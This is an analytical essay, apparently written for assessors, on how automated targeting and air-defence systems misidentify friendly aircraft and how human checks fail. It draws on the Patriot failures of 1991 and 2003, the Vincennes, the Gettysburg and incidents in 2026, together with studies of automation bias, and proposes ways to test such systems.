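Onboard target recognition has been used in war, but very little reliable information about its errors is public. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, onboard vision had close to the easiest possible task, because a parked bomber is large, stands in a known place and has few lookalikes. Success there is weak evidence that it could find one armoured vehicle in a village. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds targets by itself, which is harder, but public reports don't include how often it identifies them correctly.

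Published strike videos don't show how often machine vision picks the wrong target, because armies choose which videos to release and are unlikely to include one of a drone hitting a tractor. A "hit rate" can also count every drone that reached the object it was aimed at, whether or not that object was the right target.

The Kargu-2 reports from Libya support even less. It is disputed whether the drone was autonomous, and the UN experts did not document a particular attack in which the software demonstrably chose the target. They also did not report how many identifications were right or wrong. The case is therefore not evidence that learned target recognition works in battle, or that it failed in Libya.

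In a sales presentation in October 2020, according to Popular Science, an executive of a military sensor company showed an algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. This is a single old example, though the company presumably chose its footage with some care.

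People misidentify targets too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by the US National Security Commission on AI, calls target misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements and argues that increasingly accurate recognition software could reduce it. That may be right, and an army could test it by giving trained crews and the software the same recordings of glare, dust and snow, under the same time limit, and counting the errors of each.

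Evidence from the field will be harder to get, because an attack drone destroys its own records when it hits. The final images survive only if the drone transmits them before impact, and armies want onboard recognition largely because enemy jamming cuts the drone's communication link.

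## Check the software, the identification system and the data links

An attack drone's records are destroyed with it, but a missile battery or a cruiser survives a targeting error, along with its crew and often its logs. Investigators have therefore been able to explain several failures whose main cause was an arithmetic error in the software, the IFF system, or the radio links that pass tracks between units, rather than the sensor.

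### Patriot, 1991: a clock error of a third of a second

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

The Army had designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where batteries would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and faced much faster targets. When the radar picks up something that behaves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the radar should see it next and processes only the returns from that area, called the range gate. Finding an object inside the gate confirms that it is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place,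 the computer finds nothing there and the battery does not fire.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which never ends in binary, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 bits and cut off the rest. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that this made the stored value too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million:

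stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20)

clock error after 100 hours = 360,000 seconds ÷ 2^20 = 0.343 seconds

GAO's figures show how the error grew and how far it moved the gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

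The distances assume a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as Mach 5, about 1,680 metres a second, which would reduce the last figure to about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot can no longer track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which GAO says happens after about 20 hours of running.

Even so, an error of one part in a million should have been harmless. The computer uses only the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are a third of a second slow, the difference between them is almost exactly right. Skeel found that the errors stopped cancelling because of an incomplete software update. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the 20-year-old software cope with ballistic missiles, but they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places where it was needed. The computer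 then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole third of a second stayed in the result. The software would have tracked the Scud better if the programmers had left the old conversion everywhere.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli recordings that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but the officials did not work out this limit because they assumed that other crews did not run the system for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its last continuous run around then or earlier. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

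Restarting the computer takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. A message telling crews to do this every eight hours would probably have kept the gate in place, without anything having to be flown to Saudi Arabia. Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport had delayed the software upgrade. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, writes instead that specialists gave the upgrade low priority because they doubted anyone would run the system so long without a restart. The vague message that crews were actually sent supports Ding's explanation, though both could be true.

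American crews had no recordings of their own because Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders refused portable ones, fearing the devices would shut the system down. After the war the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that grow with running time. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

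The error at Dhahran caused a missed missile, but the same kind of fault can also make a system report an attack that isn't happening, depending on how the software uses the wrong number. In Skeel's account, the calculated time between the pulses was too long. It would have been too short if the accurate conversion had been on the other side of the subtraction. A jet that flew 250 metres in one second would then seem to have taken 0.66 seconds, at a speed of about 380 metres a second. That is faster than sound, and a rule that separates missiles from aircraft by speed might label the jet a missile. A misplaced range gate could also contain an aircraft, which the computer might treat as confirmation of a Scud.

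### Patriot, 2003: a Tornado classified as a missile

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Its missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

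The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Board listed Patriot's missile classification rule among eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The profile was very broad because it covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The Board thought the Army should have used much tighter criteria based on the known Iraqi threat.

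This rule also meant that the flight profile and the IFF query were not two independent safeguards. A missing IFF reply helped to classify the Tornado as a missile, and then seemed to confirm that classification.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times in flight. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit. The instructions for flying with a failed IFF were therefore no use to the crew, and the Board also considered them misleading.

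The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that this had made the accident more likely. The missing codes may have made no difference in this case, since a power failure could have stopped the aircraft from replying in either mode.

The battery also had no data link of its own, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing link may also explain why the crew had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes.

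If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false alarms.

US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful to an assessor because the rules, if left unchanged, would have allowed the same mistake again.

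The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He or she also recommended that the RAF modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF was carrying out the recommendations in May 2004.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Ding, the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without causing casualties. The pilot's warning equipment had apparently worked, because a radar really was tracking the aircraft. But the radar was mistaken for an enemy one, so the pilot counterattacked against a threat that did not exist.

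After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired, so batteries kept their launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this safeguard failed about a week later. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries' computers were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the predicted target. With no missile to find, it hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

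Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile paths, or "ghost tracks". A December 2004 Washington Post story, preserved in the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. If the two batteries' radars had created the ghost track together, one battery's report of the missile could not confirm the other's. Hawley writes that the F/A-18 was in the wrong place at the wrong time, but under Ding's explanation the radars may have produced the ghost track because they were following the jet.

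An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight. The order "ready" is more useful to an assessor, because its effect depended on the computer's mode. In semi-automatic mode it would have prepared the launcher, but in automatic mode it fired the interceptor. A team can list every command whose effect depends on the mode and check that crews know the current mode before they give one.

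### Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

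Two wrongly targeted aircraft in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below that, a test team would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake. But there were so few real missiles that these errors were two of Patriot's 11 engagements. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that this level of automation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, which never came.

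The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that people assumed air-defence systems routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links and software to do so did not exist, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Army had trained operators to trust software suited to a mass missile attack, even though there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, with new displays and training to support it.

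The immediate remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown was cruder. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

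### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before it was hit, and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg was directing air defence for the carrier group. It was also the first cruiser of its class to complete an extensive modernisation that included its air-defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

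A ship's watch can recognise friendly jets by their IFF replies, by the positions they report over a radio network called Link 16, and by following their tracks since take-off. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found problems with all three. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the IFF faults the crew described, including "stale" data on the screen, replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5 that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with tracks shared between ships.

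Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports that it was down that night from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm, more than two hours before the ship fired at about 11.25 pm. Although the link was back by then, the investigation listed a defect in how the ship handled friendly aircraft's reports of their own positions. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it had radar problems too.

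The carrier group had launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group then defended itself for several hours. While the jets were returning, the watch on Gettysburg changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The watch also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets were labelled "unknown", and the ship then identified them as cruise missiles.

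The watch wrongly believed that the IFF was working and that every friendly aircraft was back on deck. Given those beliefs, it was almost logical to conclude that an unknown object approaching the ship during an attack was very probably a missile. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

The warning "Stop shooting at us" reached the carrier group over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the cruiser was also tracking a third American jet but did not fire at it.

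The investigation held the cruiser's captain responsible and found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" and cohesion, and mentions no equipment fault. Anyone who read only that summary would add training but not fix the IFF. Equipment faults do not fully explain the shots either, since the crew had other evidence that the jets were friendly.

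A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF defect "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. By December 2025 the Navy had started 15 training initiatives and spent over $55 million correcting faults in the IFF and other parts of Aegis, the combat system that links these ships' radars, computers and missiles. A defect shared by the whole fleet also weakens the usual remedy of asking another ship, which may have the same fault.

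### What a missing reply is worth

The Tornado and the Super Hornets were in danger partly because they seemed not to answer IFF queries. How much weight a missing reply deserves depends on how reliably friendly aircraft reply and how many are flying. Suppose that 98 per cent of friendly aircraft answer a query and no missile does. At the Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to one missile, 80 friendly aircraft and one missile stay silent, so the chance that a silent object is a missile is one in 81. If 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft reply, only four stay silent, and the chance rises to one in five. If the weapon's own IFF equipment has failed, it gets no reply from friends or enemies, so the lack of a reply does not help to tell them apart.

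The flight profile therefore has to supply most of the evidence, which a broad profile cannot do. An assessor can also reduce the number of innocent explanations for a missing reply:

| Reason for no reply | Where it happened | How to find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's IFF has lost power | Probably the Tornado | Query each aircraft after take-off, and tell air-defence units which ones did not answer |
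| The weapon lacks the current codes | The Patriot battery, for Mode 1 | At the start of each watch, query a known friendly aircraft in every mode |
| The reply does not appear on the screen | Gettysburg | Compare the screen with a separate receiver that runs different software |
| The system does not match the reply to the right track | Gettysburg | In a trial, fly friendly aircraft close together and across each other's paths |

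Testers should then mark every line of the firing rule that counts a missing reply against an object. In an autonomous weapon, those lines should stop having any effect as soon as the IFF is faulty, and the weapon should either require stronger evidence from other sources or hold its fire. To check this, the team can disconnect the IFF during a trial with real friendly aircraft and no ammunition, and record every object the weapon would have attacked. The trial should also include failures that the weapon's self-test might miss, such as an old set of codes, because a switched-off IFF is easy to detect and neither shootdown involved one that anyone had knowingly switched off.

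### Old data on a current screen

A position that is ten seconds out of date can do more harm than no position. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers two and a half kilometres in that time. If the screen still shows a friendly symbol at the old position, the radar may pick up the real jet as a new, unlabelled object. Operators then see two aircraft instead of one, and the real one is marked as unknown. A label can also move to a different object. Ding describes one reconstruction of the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, in which the ship's computer changed the airliner's track number and the old number then went to a US Navy jet.

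An assessor can test for this by cutting the data link while a friendly aircraft is in view. The team should time how long the system takes to mark the aircraft's position as old, and note how it then labels the aircraft. "Friend, last confirmed 40 seconds ago" is accurate. "Unknown" discards the earlier identification, and a symbol that doesn't show the position is old is worse. The team should repeat the test when the link comes back, because the system may then have two tracks for one aircraft and keep the wrong label.

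To find clock errors, the team should run the weapon without a restart for several times as long as anyone expects it to run in service, and measure the tracking error every few hours. The Army would have found the 20-hour limit before anyone was killed at Dhahran if it had plotted such measurements and drawn a straight line through them. The team has to repeat the test after each software change, because the fault at Dhahran came from a change meant to make the software more accurate.

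### Faults that somebody already knew about

The people who most needed to know about a fault often did not know about it. The battery at Dhahran had no figure for how long it could safely run. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF was not working, and the watch on Gettysburg did not know that the ship's was failing. To check a handover, an assessor can ask the incoming watch, without notice, to write down which systems are degraded and how each fault affects the picture on the screen, then compare the answers with the maintenance log. An autonomous weapon may have no watch to brief, so its software has to receive the same information and change its behaviour in response.

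Someone also has to assess the combined risk of these faults. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote after the Gettysburg investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the carrier group. An intermittent IFF might be tolerable on a ship with a good data link and full radar coverage, but not on one with an unreliable data link and restricted radar. A written list of the fault combinations in which the crew must switch off automatic fire would allow that decision to be made before operations get busy.

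Ding argues that many such accidents start years earlier, when contractors settle a system's design before the people who will use it can comment, so hazards are expensive to remove by the time operators find them. The 2003 cases support this well. Ding quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operators' training. Dhahran supports the argument less well, because programmers quickly released a correction, five days after the Israeli data arrived. The failure there was in the warning to operators and the delivery of the correction.

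An assessor should therefore ask for the complete list of known defects, including those found during exercises or by allied users, with the name of the person who decided to leave each one unfixed and the reason. For a system as large as Aegis, the list will be long and most of it will be trivial. The assessor should first read about the defects that could remove a friendly label, keep an old position on the screen, or make an aircraft look faster than it is.

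## Judge what a human check can catch

If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at the same speed arrives in a third of a second, hardly longer than a person takes to see a light and press a button. A person therefore has time to check the missile before the ship shoots at it, but no time to check the grenade.

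### How much of the time is left for thinking

The crew can't use all 83 seconds to decide whether to fire. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to form a steady track, and an interceptor that averages 600 metres a second has to hit the missile at least three kilometres from the ship. The ship then has to fire within 68 seconds of the first detection. If the captain wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, the ship has to fire about 20 seconds earlier, at about 48 seconds. Tracking takes up the first 10 of those, so a person has about 38 seconds to decide.

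| Threat | Time to impact | Human check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade at 300 metres a second, fired from 100 metres | 0.3 seconds | A person decides beforehand where and when the automatic mode is on |
| Missile at 300 metres a second, first seen at 6 kilometres | 20 seconds | A person who is already following events can stop the shot |
| The same missile, first seen at 25 kilometres | 83 seconds | A person approves each shot after one or two prepared checks |
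| Drone at 50 metres a second, first seen at 10 kilometres | 200 seconds | A person approves each shot after a radio call or a look through a camera |

The crew cannot act as a human on the loop for a vehicle's grenade defence, even if the manufacturer describes the system that way. Their real control is the switch, which they can leave off while infantry or civilians are standing next to the vehicle.

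These deadlines apply only to shooting down the incoming weapon. The decision to fire back at the launcher is separate and can usually wait a little longer, although the launcher may move or fire again. If one approval covers both, the counterattack also has to be decided on within 38 seconds, which may be sooner than necessary.

### What a person needs besides time

Extra time helps only if the operator can use it to learn something new. A track labelled "missile" is the software's conclusion, and looking at it for another minute adds no information. The operator needs evidence that does not depend on that conclusion, as Petrov had in the direct picture from his satellite. It could come from a camera, a voice call to the aircraft, or a count of the friendly jets still in the air.

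The operator also needs the authority to refuse. If crews are trained to see hesitation as failure, as the Patriot crews of 2003 were, their approval is close to a formality. The operator needs a reason to doubt as well, such as knowing that nine in ten alarms are false or that the IFF has been unreliable all week.

An assessor can test a human check by comparing the share of false alarms the crew refuses with the share of real ones. If the crew refuses 20 per cent of each, the check isn't working, because the mix of alarms it acts on stays the same. A crew that refuses 80 per cent of false alarms and only 5 per cent of real ones is using information that the machine lacked. For the single sensor whose alarms were true 9 per cent of the time, about 32 per cent of the alarms this second crew acted on would be real.

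### Automation bias

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, when other available evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

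Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they are aware of it and follow the machine anyway. The two forms probably need different fixes. A designer can reduce the weak form by putting the evidence where the operator is already looking, but that won't help someone who has seen the evidence and still trusts the machine over it.

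The best recent military experiments had less alarming results than the one with the pilots. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each person gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. But they were volunteers filling in a 12-minute survey, and they answered before seeing the advice, whereas an operator who supervises an automatic gun usually sees the machine's answer first.

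A second study, *Black Box Warfare*, found the opposite of automation bias. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining its recommendations reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

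This is reassuring about soldiers who approve planned strikes, who are in no immediate danger if they reject one. It carries over poorly to air defence, where a sailor who rejects a missile warning may be dead in a minute. Distrusting a system is also different from catching its errors, since people who distrust everything reject good advice too.

The two military studies don't establish how common the bias is, and the civilian evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. But experts can also fail badly. In a study of 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a supposed AI product gave correct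 suggestions for the first 10 mammograms and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82 to 46.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. If an operator can approve a shot with one button but must go through three menus and write a reason to refuse it, the design adds to the bias towards accepting the system's suggestions.

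*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of people managing uncrewed vehicles, found that making the automation more transparent helped them use it more accurately, but showing them its confidence, as designers often propose, did not. Some earlier experiments, however, found that graded warnings helped people who were doing another task at the same time, as a ship's crew would be, so a navy should test confidence displays on its own consoles.

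A more accurate machine can make the human check less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 alarms and its crew catches half, so five get through. An upgrade cuts the errors to one in 1,000, but the crew now sees errors so rarely that it catches only a tenth of them. The upgraded system is still much safer, with an average of 0.9 errors getting through per 1,000 alarms, but a safety case that assumed the crew would still catch half would have underestimated that figure as 0.5.

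Some of what people call automation bias has another cause. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, described analysts approving targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the fault was in how the army used the system. Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong, and that the decisions reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, training the analysts to be more sceptical would not have fixed much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise looks for causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users.

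### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. But the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit it.

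The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between detection and firing from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The airliner transmitted only a civilian IFF code. But one operator was using a separate IFF display that did not follow moving aircraft automatically, and left it pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after take-off. The display probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's atmosphere. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the crew accepted the identification.

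An officer stood and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Somebody checked the flight schedule but found no matching flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, attributes this partly to a dark room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and a take-off 27 minutes late.

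The crew's reports of altitude were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The inquiry's timeline makes it possible to compare the recorded altitude with what the crew said or later remembered:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the system's data (feet) | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 | A radio warning gave 7,000 feet |
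| 20 | About 10,000 | A radio warning gave 10,000 feet, but one operator recalled a descent |
| 15 | 11,000 | One operator recalled 11,000 feet, another 7,700 |
| 12 | 12,370 | One operator recalled hearing that it had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | One operator recalled 7,800 feet, another 10,000 and falling |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet again, 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as its wreckage fell toward the sea. The inquiry concluded that at least one operator remembered that figure from this moment.

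A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised the inquiry on why several people remembered a descent that never happened. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress is so sure of a story that they unconsciously distort new data to fit it. The inquiry also considered a simpler mistake, in which an operator read out the falling range and others took it for altitude.

Cox gives a third explanation, the reused track number described earlier. In his account, the captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's old number, and was told about a descending US Navy jet instead. The inquiry ruled out a track mix-up over the data link, but its timeline records that about two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 and the system showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots that crew members remembered for the supposed F-14,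 while the airliner was doing about 380. This supports Cox, at least on the speed. If Cox is right, the software's reuse of a track number caused some of what looks like panic.

The aircraft's correct altitude was available, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show it. His main adviser on air defence had it on a console directly ahead, but did not look at it before passing on a mistaken report that the aircraft was descending. General Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought this mistaken report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified, closing and silent. The silence was weak evidence that it was hostile, because the ship had called only on two distress frequencies, and the inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the civilian one.

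Captain Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds. He declined a recommendation to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an F-14 might emit. The delay was sensible, but it brought him little except more reports from the same few people. Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides had correctly judged that the contact was an airliner, according to Cox, but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave a better picture. That assumption is the closest thing to automation bias in the episode.

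The crew of the Vincennes believed one another over their instruments. Aegis showed a climb, a speed and a civilian transponder code, all of which a military jet can produce. Admiral Crowe's review states that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, so Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that it correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

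### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz, 2026

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during Iranian attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones.

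Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who pointed to at least one Kuwaiti fighter, though "air defences" suggests a missile battery. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three people familiar with the first accounts, that a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

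A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF, then identify it by eye if there is no friendly reply, and still hold fire unless it shows hostile intent. If one pilot fired all three missiles, each of those steps either failed or did not happen. Nobody has said publicly which, and it is unclear whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF replies. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported Congressional Research Service figures that list all three jets as lost to friendly fire, but CENTCOM does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation.

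New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presents the loss as a warning about AI but concedes that the public may never know whether software or people were at fault. It cites no evidence that an automated system chose the targets. The reports about the Kuwaiti pilot suggest a human decision, but they do not rule out an earlier wrong label on a display or wrong call from a ground controller.

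Even less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, CENTCOM gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats in the area (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) adds that the pilot was in good condition and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

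"Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot chose the wrong aircraft or that a missile locked on to the wrong one, among other things. CENTCOM had not identified the other aircraft's sensors, software or mode of operation, and a full investigation was under way. For now, an assessor can count both incidents as unintended engagements, but neither as a failure of automation.

### The case for more automation

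People made many of the mistakes on Vincennes, and very possibly over Kuwait. They get tired and frightened, and they misread displays. On Gettysburg, a new watch took over without knowing that the IFF was faulty. Software keeps a record of a fault through a change of watch, provided that somebody has entered it. The inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" the airliner if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

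An uncrewed system can also wait longer before firing. Captain Rogers was responsible for the lives of his crew, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. An uncrewed boat in the same place could have let the approaching aircraft come within five miles, or fly overhead, while risking only the loss of the boat.

Automation can even give people more time to decide. A captain who trusts an automatic gun to stop a missile in the last few kilometres can wait until the contact is clearer before deciding whether to fire the ship's long-range missiles. Without the gun, the captain has to decide much earlier. Only an automatic system can defend against the grenade.

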